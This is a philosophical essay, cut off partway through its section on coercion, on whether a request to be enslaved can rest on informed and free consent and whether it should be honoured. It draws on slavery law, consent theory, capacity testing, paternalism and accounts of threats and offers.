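# Requests to be enslaved: when consent is informed and free, and whether it should be honoured

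## What the request asks for and what honouring it means

A person who asks to be enslaved is asking someone else to control them as an owner controls property, with no right to leave. David Ellerman recounts in *The Historical and Modern Arguments Against Contractual Slavery* that Justinian's codification of Roman law listed self-sale among the ways of becoming a slave. A free person over twenty could let someone sell him and take a share of the price. In the decade before the American Civil War, at least six states passed laws that let a free Black person choose to become a slave. Some free Black Virginians petitioned to do so, in circumstances that make it natural to suspect they were forced. Most philosophers now think that nobody may hold a slave, even by agreement. A few disagree, including Robert Nozick, who believed that a free system would let people sell themselves.

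The asker is whoever makes the request, which might be a person or a mind that someone designed to want to serve. The prospective master is the person or body that would hold the asker. Whoever has to judge the request, whether a friend, an official or the prospective master, first needs to know what the asker wants, because the word "slave" leaves much of that unclear.

### What counts as enslavement

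The usual legal definition of slavery comes from a treaty concluded in Geneva in 1926. The amended text of the United Nations' *Slavery Convention* (1955) defines slavery as "the status or condition of a person" over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership".

States generally no longer recognise property in persons, so if slavery required legal ownership, no one would count as a slave. Allain (2007), an international lawyer writing on enslavement before the International Criminal Court, stressed that the treaty defines slavery by the powers that go with ownership, not by ownership itself. The words "status or condition" also support this reading. In *Slavery Convention*, a 2017 note for the United Nations, Allain explains that status is a matter of law and condition a matter of fact, and that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights read the definition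 in 2016 as covering both.

*The Bellagio–Harvard Guidelines on the Legal Parameters of Slavery*, produced in 2012 by a group of lawyers, historians and campaigners called the Research Network on the Legal Parameters of Slavery, describe in detail which powers are an owner's. They start from possession, which means controlling a person as one might control a thing, and so taking away much of that person's liberty for a period whose end the person cannot know. Possession makes the other powers available, including selling the person, using them, profiting from them and leaving them to an heir. Control of this kind has to be shown first, because unpaid work is evidence of slavery only where such control exists.

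Hard work, obedience and low pay do not by themselves make someone a slave. A live-in carer who works sixteen hours a day for almost nothing may be suffering a serious wrong, but nobody possesses her if she can take her passport and leave. A well-fed servant with light duties is still a slave if the family can lend him to a cousin and would drag him back if he left.

The 1926 definition of slavery does not require that the slave be unwilling, so someone enslaved at their own request is still a slave under it. The Forced Labour Convention of 1930, by contrast, covers only work for which a person "has not offered himself voluntarily". The supplementary treaty of 1956 requires states to abolish serfdom and debt bondage. Under its definitions, serfdom can arise by agreement, and debt bondage arises from a debtor's pledge of services.

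Older writers defined slavery more narrowly than the modern test does. John Locke, whom Ellerman quotes at length, denied that anyone could consent to a master's absolute power over his life. He accepted that people had sold themselves, but only to "Drudgery, not to Slavery", because the buyer had no such power. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, condemned "strict slavery" but defended a master's right to perpetual service as a longer version of an apprentice's seven years. By the modern test, some of Locke's drudges were probably slaves, since a buyer can possess a person without having the right to kill them. The word a person uses in the request is therefore a poor guide to what they are asking for.

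### The terms to write down

Danny Frederick's *Voluntary Slavery* (2014) defends a limited form of the practice and gives the clearest account of what a slavery contract contains. From a stated date, the slave has a legal duty to obey all the owner's commands. The owner can cancel this duty but the slave cannot, and the owner may use force, or hire others to use it, to secure obedience. Frederick contrasts this with employment, where a worker has to obey only during working hours and only on matters that belong to the job. She can quit, and if she walks out, her employer may at most seek compensation.

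The first term to settle is the range of commands, and a short phrase can hide how wide that range is. The American enlistment form, the US Department of Defense's *DD Form 4/1* (2001), describes enlistment as "more than an employment agreement" and requires recruits to obey all lawful orders. It also states that Congress can change the governing laws at any time. NNOMY's *The Military Enlistment Document Is Fraudulent*, a polemic from a group that opposes military recruitment of the young, objects to a related clause that lets later changes alter pay and duties regardless of what the document provides. The slave's obligations are even more open-ended, because Frederick excludes only commands to break the law. The asker therefore agrees to orders that nobody has yet thought of.

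How long a commitment lasts and whether a person can leave it early are separate terms. According to the US Army's *Service Commitment*, a new soldier commits to eight years, typically about four on active duty and four in the reserve. Hango (2023), in *Military Service Obligation*, a paper for the Vermont legislature, adds that enlisted members cannot leave in mid-enlistment except in cases such as medical need or extreme hardship. The Vatican's *Code of Canon Law* provides for both temporary, renewable religious vows and perpetual ones, which last for life. According to the IntraText edition of the *Code of Canon Law*, a member under temporary vows can obtain permission to leave for a grave reason. After perpetual vows the reasons must be very grave, and under *Canon 691*, on the site Canon Law Ninja, the head of the institute forwards the petition to the Holy See or, for some institutes,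 the local bishop.

The important difference is who decides whether a person can leave. An employee decides for herself. A nun applies to an authority outside her convent, and a soldier applies to one that has rules about hardship. A slave can apply only to the owner, who gains most by refusing.

Punishment has to be considered separately, because a duty to obey does not settle what happens after disobedience. In the pure form that Frederick describes, punishment has no limit, and the owner may kill the slave. JURIST's *International Criminal Court issues new anti-slavery guidelines* reports that the court's policy on slavery crimes counts corporal punishment for attempts to escape among the markers of enslavement.

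People who ask to be enslaved to a particular master may not have considered that they could be transferred to someone else. Frederick's four clauses bind the slave to a named owner and do not provide for a sale, but the Research Network treats sale, gift and inheritance as typical exercises of an owner's power. Under that kind of ownership, a man who wants to belong to a woman he admires could come to belong to her creditors or her son.

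In Roman law the child of a slave mother was also a slave. Ellerman quotes the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel von Pufendorf, who tried to present this as a bargain in which the master fed the infant and the grown child owed a lifetime of work in return. But the infant had not agreed to this bargain. Frederick leaves the question of children to further legislation, which is a large gap in a scheme based on agreement.

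Frederick points out that if the asker is paid, the owner can order the slave to hand the money back once the slavery begins, because the owner then has no duties to the slave. The asker must therefore spend the money or give it away beforehand, and any promise of later payment or kind treatment depends entirely on the owner's goodwill.

The table compares six arrangements. The row for fixed-term bondage follows Frederick's proposal, which caps the contract at around five years, forbids killing and requires the slave to give away all property before the term starts.

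| Arrangement | Range of commands | Duration | Right of exit | Punishment | Resale | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Job-related, in working hours | Until either side ends it | At any time, perhaps with compensation to pay | Dismissal or a claim for money; no force | No | Unaffected |
| Military enlistment (US) | All lawful orders | Eight years, part of it in reserve | In mid-term, only in exceptional cases | Military law | No | Unaffected |
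| Religious vows (Catholic) | Superiors' orders under the institute's rules | Temporary or for life | By permission, for grave or very grave reasons | Church discipline | No | Unaffected |
| Indenture | Service under a written deed | A term of years; seven or sometimes more for Blackstone's apprentice | Generally none before the term ends | Varies with the deed and local law | Varies with the deed and local law | Varies with the deed and local law |
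| Fixed-term bondage (Frederick's plan) | All lawful commands | Up to about five years, renewable | None before the term ends, unless the owner agrees | Force, short of killing | No provision | Left to further legislation |
| Chattel slavery | All commands, or all lawful ones | Life, unless the owner frees the slave | None | Force, in the pure form without limit | Sale, gift or inheritance | The mother's status passes to them |

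No single column distinguishes slavery from the other arrangements. A soldier gives up the freedom to leave for years, and a nun may promise obedience for life, but their superiors cannot sell them. Fixed-term bondage is harder to classify. The Research Network's guidelines describe a period that is indeterminate for the person held, which might exclude a contract with a dependable end date, but the treaty's own definition has no such condition. If the master in practice decides whether the end date counts, it makes little difference to the classification. Someone judging a real request would do well to add a seventh row for it and fill in every cell, because a request that leaves "resale" or "children" blank is incomplete.

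### What consent does

Suppose the terms are written down and the asker agrees to them. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Richard Pettigrew explains what consent does, using the example of an ornament on a shelf. A visitor who takes the ornament without permission wrongs its owner, but one who accepts it as a gift does not, because the owner's consent has released the visitor from the duty not to take it.

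In *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*, Healey (2018) argues that when X validly consents to Y's doing something, X cancels a duty, based on X's right, that Y owed X not to do it. Y then has what Healey calls a directed permission, which means that, other things being equal, Y will not wrong X by going ahead. This permission does not cover wrongs to other people. If X lets Y eat X's salad but Y has promised Z not to, Y still wrongs Z by eating it. Hurd (2024), in *The Normative Force of Consent*, describes a family of theories with the same limit, on which consent removes the wrong to the person who gives it but may not be enough to make the act moral.

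Everyone ordinarily has a duty not to lock the asker up, beat them or sell them. Valid consent would cancel such duties for the prospective master. It could not cancel the master's duties to other people, and it might not cancel all of the master's duties to the asker. Healey imagines a patient who agrees to either of two operations. The surgeon still wrongs the patient by choosing the one she believes is worse, because her duty of care has a separate basis. A prospective master who is also the asker's doctor or guardian is in a similar position.

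Consent to enslavement must also cover more than consent to the ornament. Healey distinguishes consent that permits an act from consent to an authority, which lets the authority impose new duties on the consenter. A request to be enslaved involves both, because the asker permits confinement and accepts whatever duties the master later invents. The asker also gives up the power to withdraw any of this consent.

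A person can sincerely say yes without giving valid consent. Threats are the clearest case. In Pettigrew's example, a patient signs a consent form because her family has threatened to cut her off, and a surgeon who knows this does wrong by operating. Ignorance can also invalidate consent. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* describes a research subject who willingly took an experimental injection and is surprised to hear a week later that it carried risks, since a doctor gave it to him. Pettigrew also considers someone who sincerely wants to give things away because their family punished every selfish wish. He thinks accepting a gift from such a person is somewhat wrong, though less wrong than taking the thing without any offer. If he is right, validity comes in degrees, and a judge who must call consent either valid or invalid will sometimes have to force an intermediate case into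 one category.

### Three questions about one request

A request to be enslaved raises three separate questions: whether the consent is valid, whether the request is reasonable given the asker's aims and alternatives, and whether anyone should honour it.

Suppose Daniel, a competent and well-informed man of forty, asks his friend Ruth to own him for life because making decisions torments him. Nobody has pressured him. Even if his consent is valid, the request may still be bad for him, since Ruth could instead manage his money and diary for a year, which would spare him most decisions and let him stop if she turned cruel. And even if lifelong slavery did suit Daniel, it could harm Ruth's two small children, who would grow up watching their mother keep a man locked up.

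In a different case, Daniel's brother will kill him unless he becomes Ruth's slave. Daniel would be reasonable to agree, but his consent wouldn't count because he gave it under threat. Ruth should take him in without making him her slave.

Frederick would not fully separate the first two questions. He holds that one person may use another only if the other agrees in the hope of some benefit and that benefit is possible. His example is a young man who offers his organs for transplant because he believes that his body will grow better ones. The surgeon must refuse because that benefit is impossible. But the case can also be described as a failure of understanding, which would make it a question of whether the young man's consent is valid. The harder cases are those in which the benefit is real but the harm is terrible. Frederick mentions two other defenders of voluntary slavery, Walter Block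 and Stephen Kershnar, who point to a parent who sells himself to buy food or medicine for his family. Selling himself may be the parent's best available choice, but that does not show that a buyer with money to spare should accept the offer.

### Permitting, accepting and enforcing

Honouring the request can mean permitting, accepting or enforcing the arrangement, and different people do each. Permitting it means leaving the two parties alone, which is mostly a matter for the state. Accepting it means becoming the master. Enforcing it means holding the asker to the agreement after they want to leave.

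Debate about voluntary slavery tends to concentrate on the person asking, so it is easy to overlook the difference between permitting someone to become a slave and accepting them as one. Frederick points out that slavery also requires an owner, so a defence of it must show that it is permissible to own a slave as well as to be one. He compares someone who is free to become a slave but has no possible owner to a woman who is free to marry but lives where there are no eligible bachelors. If Daniel asks Ruth to own him and she refuses, he has no claim against her.

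In ordinary employment, the law lets people promise their future labour, but courts will not force them to perform it. Frank Knight, a founder of the Chicago school of economics whom Ellerman quotes, thought this was a defect because it stops workers from raising money against their earning power the way owners can against other property.

Frederick thinks that an arrangement the law permits but does not enforce would not be slavery. If the slave can cancel, the owner can do only what the slave puts up with, and the two are "play-acting". He describes a weak-willed person who longs to serve, knows that he will quit when service gets hard, and wants someone to hold him to it, much as a patient might enter a detoxification programme whose staff will ignore his pleas for a drink. Without enforcement, this person would not get what he is asking for. Frederick wants the law to provide it, but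 only for a fixed term, since people change and make mistakes about what will fulfil them.

A master needs force only when the slave no longer wishes to obey. Permitting and accepting the request can therefore rest on what the asker wants today, but enforcing it requires a reason to rank an earlier wish above a present one. In the detoxification case, a few weeks without drink may serve an aim that the patient still has at the end of them. It is much less clear that forty years of service would do the same for a slave. Permitting the agreement is also separate from enforcing it only if someone will let Daniel out when he wants to leave. If the state lets Ruth bolt the door and stays away when he hammers on it, she is enforcing the agreement with the state's permission.

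### Autonomy and the puzzle

Autonomy, in the basic sense, is self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes an autonomous person as one who acts on considerations and desires that are in some sense her own and not simply imposed on her. It distinguishes basic autonomy, a minimal standing that most adults have, from an ideal that few if any people attain. Basic autonomy is enough to give a person a claim against others who would overrule her for her own good.

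Respect for people's choices about their own lives gives reasons both to grant and to refuse a request to be enslaved, because refusing overrides such a choice, while granting the request ends the asker's power to make any more of them. John Stuart Mill's argument against slavery contracts starts from that loss of power.

Reath (1998), in *Normative dimensions of autonomy*, notes that the usual conceptions of autonomy allow a person to decide, on reflection, to take on binding obligations. People do so whenever they borrow money. But a borrower knows roughly what she owes and keeps control of the rest of her life, whereas a slave's obligations cover everything and someone else decides them as time goes on.

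Philosophers also disagree about what the slave loses. Joel Feinberg, as cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia, distinguished four meanings of "autonomy": the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, a personal ideal, and a set of rights over oneself. A slave may keep the capacity while losing the rights and most of the condition. Some theorists hold that a person who lives under another's constraint is not autonomous, however freely she entered that life. Critics reply that this reserves the word "autonomous" for ways of life the theorist approves of. That objection has force against dismissing Daniel's request merely because of what it asks for, but it does not show that his later self must live with the result.

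The puzzle also affects the three acts differently. A prospective master who declines the request doesn't override the asker's choice, since the asker never had a right to her services. A state that forbids the arrangement does override the asker's present choice, and owes the asker a justification. A state that refuses to enforce the arrangement sets aside what the asker said earlier in favour of what the same person says now.

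## Whether the asker can decide and knows what is being given up

A state that forbids Daniel's request, or a friend who refuses it for his own good, needs a reason to override his judgement. The most obvious reason would be that he cannot make this decision or doesn't know what he is agreeing to. Doctors face the same problem when a patient who seems confused accepts or refuses an operation, and an examiner can adapt their methods to assess Daniel.

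### The four abilities

In *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988), the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and psychologist Thomas Grisso identified four skills in the legal standards for competence: communicating a choice, understanding the relevant information, appreciating one's situation and its consequences, and reasoning with the information. They later helped build an interview around these skills. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes it as the most widely used instrument of its kind. The table adapts the four skills to Daniel's request that Ruth own him.

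| Ability | A question for Daniel | An answer that should worry the examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing a choice | What exactly do you want Ruth to do? | It changes from one hour to the next |
| Understanding | In your own words, what could Ruth do if you disobeyed her? | "She would have to let me go" |
| Appreciation | What would your days be like if Ruth came to dislike you? | "That happens to other people" |
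| Reasoning | Why wouldn't a year of service that you could end at any time be enough? | It has no connection with anything he says he wants |

Appreciation is probably the test an eager asker is most likely to fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an elderly woman with gangrenous feet who could repeat what her surgeons had told her, including that she might die without an amputation. But she kept talking about what she would do once her feet healed. Daniel might likewise agree that Ruth could sell him next month, and then describe the garden he will plant behind her house over the next ten years.

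The examiner has to assess Daniel's ability to make this particular decision. How well he manages other things, such as money or a business, doesn't settle whether he can make it, and neither does a psychiatric diagnosis. In *Abilities of Patients to Consent to Psychiatric and Medical Treatments*, Grisso and Appelbaum tested people recently admitted to hospital with schizophrenia, depression or heart disease, along with matched groups of healthy people. They found significant impairment in only a minority of each group, although the patients with schizophrenia and depression did worse on understanding and reasoning.

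Someone can also pass the test while a disorder drives the choice. Jacinta Tan and colleagues, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, interviewed ten young women with anorexia and gave them Appelbaum and Grisso's test. The women scored about as well as healthy people, but they also said that being thin mattered more to them than family, friends, education or life itself. Critics of the four-ability test similarly worry that a depressed person may understand a risk and not care about it. A depressed asker could accurately describe the beatings a master might inflict and see no reason to avoid them.

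Scott Kim, a psychiatrist and bioethicist, has proposed adding an "ability to value" to the test. The examiner would ask whether the values behind a decision are the person's own and, if they seem out of character, whether they appeared with an illness. If Daniel has dreaded decisions since his teens, his request fits a long-standing trait. If the dread began three weeks after he stopped taking an antidepressant, the examiner should wait until he has had treatment. She shouldn't rely only on his own account, because people under questioning sometimes invent reasons. Tony Hope and colleagues suggested that a doctor's request for a logical argument leads some patients with anorexia to say they would rather risk death than gain weight, although they had no such preference before the conversation. The examiner may learn more from old letters, or from a sister who has known Daniel for forty years,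 than from a second interview.

### The sliding scale

In their 1989 book *Deciding for Others*, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued that the standard for capacity should rise with the harm a mistaken choice would cause, which would affect how well Daniel must do on these questions. Suppose a patient will die without a safe and effective treatment. Accepting it by mistake would do her little harm, but refusing it by mistake would kill her. On their view, doctors may therefore require more ability from her before they respect a refusal than before they respect an acceptance. They defend this on the ground that capacity is tested in order to balance a patient's freedom to choose against her welfare.

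Critics find it odd that a person's ability could depend on what is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a cookery student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. She is no worse a cook on the day when a failed omelette would lose her a place at chef school, but the school might reasonably want to see more omelettes before admitting her. The scale is easier to defend if it sets how sure the examiner must be that Daniel has the four abilities. A brief conversation might be enough if he wanted to work for Ruth for a weekend. The examiner would want several interviews, a second examiner and evidence from people who know him if he wanted to be her slave for life.

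Another objection is that examiners can use the scale to enforce their own tastes. Doctors used to assume that patients who refused a beneficial treatment were incompetent. Current practice tries to prevent this by looking at how a patient reaches a decision, whatever the decision is. An examiner who finds servitude degrading could do the same as those doctors by raising the standard until every asker failed. To guard against this, she should set the standard by features of the choice she can identify without approving or disapproving of it: how bad the worst outcome is, how likely it is, and whether the person could undo it. She should apply the same standard to irrevocable choices she admires, such as entering a monastery under vows that nobody could lift.

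Consent to lifelong slavery would still have to meet a very high standard, mainly because the slave loses the means of correcting any mistake. Failing the test also has different consequences than it does in medicine. When a patient lacks capacity, someone else decides for her, and doctors may treat her against her will. Nobody else can consent to slavery on Daniel's behalf, so if he fails, he stays free. Wrongly finding that he lacks capacity still insults him and denies him something he wants, but it harms him much less than wrongly finding that he has capacity could.

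### Feinberg's presumption

Joel Feinberg, a liberal philosopher of law, would put the burden of proof on anyone who wants the enslavement to go ahead. This reflects his soft paternalism, which Arneson describes in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. On this view, the criminal law should never stop people from harming themselves through choices that are voluntary enough, but it may stop them when their choices are not. Hard paternalism would override fully voluntary choices too. Sommers, in *Commonsense Consent* (2020), quotes Feinberg's example of someone who sprinkles arsenic on his eggs because he thinks it is salt. Stopping him does not thwart his choice, since he never chose to eat poison.

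Feinberg presumed that a request to be enslaved is not fully voluntary. Hardly anyone wants to be a slave, the harm is extreme, and ignorance, pressure or illness would explain most requests better than a settled wish would. He also thought the law might refuse to enforce any slavery contract, even though a few might be voluntary, because tests of voluntariness are expensive and unreliable.

A much worse defence of the presumption is the circular argument that nobody sane would ask to be a slave, so Daniel, who has asked, is not sane. Its only evidence of insanity is the request the examiner is supposed to be judging, so nothing Daniel said in an interview could change the verdict. The argument also conflicts with how doctors treat other terrible choices. They accept that a competent Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion and die, and that a dialysis patient may choose death over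 a life she finds unbearable.

A competent person could have reasons to ask to be enslaved. Daniel wants relief from making decisions. Someone else might want to give up his will as a religious discipline, or might be so devoted to one person that belonging to her seems the best life he could have. Kershnar (2003), in *A liberal argument for slavery*, denies that consent to slavery must be involuntary or irrational, and mentions an offender who accepts it instead of harsh punishment.

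Most such reasons, however, are reasons to serve, and someone can serve while keeping the right to leave. The examiner should therefore ask what Daniel gains by giving up that right. He might answer that if he could leave, he would have to decide every morning whether to stay. Frederick's weak-willed servant, who expects to quit when service gets hard, also has an answer. An asker without an answer has not yet given a reason to be enslaved.

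The presumption can also rest on how often sound requests occur, which avoids the circularity. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 in every 1,000 requests are sound, meaning fully voluntary, and that an examiner judges nine in ten of each kind correctly. She would approve 45 of the sound requests but also 95 of the 950 defective ones, so about two-thirds of her approvals would be mistaken. If she approved only one in a hundred defective requests, about five in six of her approvals would be correct. Nobody knows the real proportions, and the presumption would be much weaker if sound requests turned out to be common.

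Daniel could rebut this by showing that his wish to be enslaved has lasted for years, including periods when he was well, and that he has tried milder arrangements and can say why they failed. He could describe a bad master as vividly as a good one. It would also help if he wanted to have the wish. Sneddon (2001), in *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*, explains autonomous choice in terms of wanting something and also wanting to want it. Someone who longs to serve but wishes he didn't fails that test.

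If no evidence could rebut the presumption, the state's policy would no longer be soft paternalism. Pope, in a study of hard paternalism, accuses Feinberg of stretching the definition of soft paternalism to cover hard restrictions. A ban that treats every asker's choice as defective, whatever the asker can prove, looks like an example. Shafer-Landau (2005) writes in *Liberalism and Paternalism* that Feinberg's case against legal paternalism once convinced him but that he is now less sure of it. Someone who shares his doubts could defend the ban openly as hard paternalism, without pretending that Daniel is confused.

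### What the asker must be told

Even someone with all four abilities cannot use them on facts he doesn't have. Before Daniel's agreement could count as informed, he would need to know every term of the arrangement, from the range of commands to the status of any children, and the worst treatment that each term allows. He would also need to know:

- what would happen to him if Ruth died or went bankrupt;
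- whether a court would enforce the agreement and whether Ruth would be committing a crime;
- how Ruth has treated people who depended on her, and what she hopes to gain;
- which less drastic arrangements would meet the same need.

Most of these facts exist when Daniel asks, so someone can tell him. But Ruth cannot tell him what she will order him to do in eleven years, because she hasn't decided. If someone else owns him by then, Ruth may never have met the person who will decide. A surgeon, by contrast, can tell a patient what she is going to cut and how often the operation goes wrong.

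A defender of the contract could reply that people often agree to a range of possibilities without knowing which will occur. Someone who gives a friend a signed blank cheque doesn't know what amount the friend will write, but he knows how much is in the account. Daniel could likewise consent to the worst case if someone described it to him. He might still agree after hearing that his owner could forbid him to speak, send him abroad or keep him from his mother's funeral.

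This reply works only if the asker really accepts the worst case. Daniel probably expects kind treatment and agrees because he trusts Ruth. The examiner can test this by asking whether he would sign the same agreement with a stranger. If he wouldn't, he is consenting to life with Ruth as he imagines it, which the agreement doesn't guarantee.

Agreeing to unlimited commands also removes a protection that consent usually carries. Under American law, as Sommers explains, police officers who get permission to search for particular items may not use it to search for whatever they like. If they do, the householder can complain that they went beyond what he allowed. If Daniel has agreed to obey every order, no order from Ruth can go beyond what he allowed, so he can never make that complaint.

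In *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, Taylor rejects the common view that ignorance and false beliefs make a person's decisions less autonomous. If he is right, Daniel's choice could be his own even if he knew little about what would follow. But Ruth would still need to know which duties he had released her from. If he believes she can never sell him, he has not permitted her to sell him, however autonomous his decision was.

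### Experiences nobody can value in advance

Even with a complete list of the facts, Daniel wouldn't know what it is like to be a slave. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach people something they could not have learned in any other way, and also change what they care about. Someone who has never had such an experience cannot work out how good or bad it would be for them. They can't rely on their present preferences either, since the experience may replace those preferences. Paul's best-known example is having a first child.

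Slavery seems to fit her description. Daniel can imagine taking orders, but he has never woken up knowing that he can't leave and that someone else will decide what he does for the rest of his life. After ten years he might want different things. In a trial period he would learn about the work but not much about captivity, because he would know he could go home.

If this made his consent invalid, however, it would also invalidate a couple's decision to have a baby. The same difficulty applies more widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites studies showing that most people predict their own feelings poorly, and it warns that a test requiring good predictions would find too many adults incompetent. Any acceptable test has to let most ordinary adults make most of their own decisions.

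Paul suggested that people could decide whether to have children on the basis of whether they want to discover what the new life would be like. Curiosity about what it is like to be a slave could likewise give an asker a reason to begin, but it gives him no reason to make leaving impossible, since he will have found out long before the end. Prospective parents can also learn from the many people who have raised children and are free to complain about it. A slave's testimony is much less reliable if his owner can punish him for what he says.

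Her argument therefore cannot show that Daniel lacks capacity, but it weakens any request that depends on his prediction that he will be happy. A request made for another reason, such as a payment that will save his daughter's life, avoids this difficulty, although an examiner would then have to look closely at his desperation.

### When the asker has been deceived

Most philosophers and lawyers hold that a serious lie invalidates consent. Sommers, a legal scholar, tested whether ordinary Americans agree. In one scenario, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men, Frank lies and says he is single, and she agrees to sleep with him. The 100 people who read it rated how far Ellen had consented, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants strongly condemned what Frank did, but their average rating was 77, and only 12% gave a rating below 50. In another scenario, a surgeon falsely tells a patient that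 his insurance will cover an ankle operation, knowing that the patient would otherwise refuse it. Of 97 participants, 66% rated the patient's consent above the midpoint.

When someone lied to get consent to a police search, a research study or a house sale, the average consent ratings were between 73 and 82. Sommers then gave the five main scenarios to a nationally representative sample of 252 people, and most of them saw consent in every one. People saw much less consent when a threat was used. Among 111 participants, the average consent rating was 76 when a man lied about being married and 31 when he threatened to reveal a woman's embarrassing secret.

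The pattern has exceptions. When a surgeon lied about insurance cover for a bunion operation, 52 readers gave an average rating of 42, below the midpoint. Another 49 readers gave a much lower average, 8, when the surgeon operated after the patient had said no. When a man lied about having HIV and infection followed, the average rating was 49.

In an experiment with 604 participants, Sommers also looked at which lies people think matter to consent. In one version, Brett volunteers to be medically examined in front of students because he wants to help them learn. Participants saw more consent when the professor lied about whether the students would learn anything than when he lied about which part of Brett's body he would examine, even though they thought the teaching mattered more to Brett. They seemed to care whether the lie changed what kind of act the examination was. In *Commonsense Consent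 and Action Representation* (2023), Sommers reports that a linguistic test of how people describe actions predicts their judgements about consent.

Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, analysed answers from 364 people who read about consent to surgery, sex or a police search. Participants were less likely to accept consent from someone who could not reason about the decision. But they were no less likely to accept it from a capable person who agreed without thinking than from one who had thought it through.

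An examiner who followed these judgements would approve requests she should reject. Suppose Daniel asks to be enslaved only because he wants to belong to Ruth. She promises never to sell him, but she has already agreed a price with a stranger. Many of Sommers's participants might say that Daniel consented to slavery and was misled only about a side issue. But consent is supposed to let people decide according to what matters to them, and Sommers criticises the popular view for applying one standard to everyone. She adds that community opinion can be wrong and that a survey cannot settle what the law should be.

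The experiments also concerned limited acts, such as one operation or one search. It may be reasonable to let a capable adult agree to ankle surgery on a whim, but much less so to let him give up the rest of his life that way. A reviewer for the law journal Jotwell considers the findings of Demaree-Cotton and Sommers robust but urges caution about extending them to other settings. The abstract of a talk at the University of Oxford's *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent* defends the view that popular ideas of consent are relevant to ethics. Even if they are, they need not decide whether to honour a request for enslavement, which is so unlike the cases participants considered.

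The findings help predict how a deceived asker might behave. One of Sommers's participants said his doctor had lied to him about insurance cover, but that he had still consented of his own free will. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, found that consumers tend to treat a written contract as final even after fraud, and that telling them about consumer protection law only partly changes their minds. Daniel might discover Ruth's lie, blame himself for believing her and never complain. The examiner should therefore check Ruth's claims herself before Daniel signs anything, by asking Ruth's bank, her family and anyone who has worked for her.

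## Whether someone is forcing the request

Even if Daniel has all four abilities, knows every term of the arrangement and has heard no lies from Ruth, he may be asking only because his brother has threatened to kill him if he stays free. Kiener, in *Coercion*, distinguishes physical coercion, which pushes or confines a body, from volitional coercion, which arranges someone's options so that they choose what the coercer wants. When kidnappers drag someone away, that person hasn't requested anything. Since Daniel has made a request, the examiner is mostly looking for a threat.

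### Telling a threat from an offer

Most modern accounts of coercion start from a 1969 essay by Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarises his account: a coercer wants to stop someone from doing something and announces a consequence that would make doing it less attractive. The victim believes the announcement and holds back, at least partly to avoid the consequence. If Daniel thought his brother's threat was a joke and made his request to Ruth for reasons of his own, the brother would only have attempted coercion.

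Threats and offers have the same form, since each says what one person will do depending on what another does. The examiner can tell them apart in four steps:

1. Write down what the proposer will do if the asker agrees and what the proposer will do if he refuses.
2. Take whichever of these the asker likes less.
3. Compare it with a baseline, meaning the situation he would be in if nobody had made the proposal.
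4. If it leaves him worse off than the baseline, the proposal is a threat. Otherwise it is an offer.

Daniel's brother will kill him if he refuses to become Ruth's slave and leave him alone if he agrees. This is a threat, because refusing would leave Daniel worse off than he would normally be. Suppose instead that Ruth will pay his mother's debts if he becomes her slave and do nothing if he refuses. Refusing would leave him where he was, so she has made an offer, though a terrible one. Food for a starving man in return for his freedom is also an offer on this test, if nobody is keeping food from him. His difficulty is desperation, which raises separate questions. Some proposals combine a reward for agreeing with a penalty for refusing. If the brother promises Daniel a car for going to Ruth and a beating for staying away, the beating makes the proposal a threat.

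### Choosing the baseline

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In his example, an owner who beats his slave every day for no reason proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, because refusing brings only the usual beating, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should beat the slave. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient would prefer. The slave would prefer a life without beatings, so the proposal is a threat.

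Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book *Coercion* is the usual starting point for later work, used a two-part test for coercion. The proposer must threaten to make the recipient worse off than he ought to be, which often means violating his rights, and the recipient must have no reasonable choice but to give in. Wertheimer would agree with Nozick that the slave owner makes a threat.

They give different answers in another of Nozick's cases, which *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman 1981) discusses. A drug supplier usually sells an addict a dose for $20. One day he says that he will sell it only if the addict also does something disagreeable. Zimmerman supposes that the supplier ought to sell him nothing. The addict prefers the usual sale to no sale, so for Nozick the new condition is a threat. Wertheimer's test seems to give the opposite answer, because the addict has no right to the drug and refusing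 to sell it wouldn't make him worse off than he ought to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer allowed different baselines for different purposes, but he needed a moral one to decide when coercion is wrong or relieves its victim of responsibility.

The same disagreement could arise over Daniel. Suppose Ruth has let him live rent-free in her spare room for six years, has never promised him anything, and now says he must leave unless he becomes her slave. Nozick would call this a threat because Daniel prefers the life he has had. On Wertheimer's test it looks like an offer, since Ruth doesn't owe him a room. But six years of dependence may give Daniel a claim to reasonable notice. If it does, and Ruth says he must be out tonight, she is threatening to leave him worse off than he ought to be. An examiner using Wertheimer's test therefore has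 to settle what Ruth owes Daniel before deciding whether she is coercing him.

Legal rights are a poor guide to whether someone is forcing the request. Kiener describes a blackmailer who threatens to report a person's crimes unless that person joins a clinical trial. Reporting a crime is legitimate, but some theorists count the proposal as coercive because the report has nothing to do with the trial. Ruth would be doing the same if she offered to keep quiet about Daniel's tax fraud in exchange for owning him.

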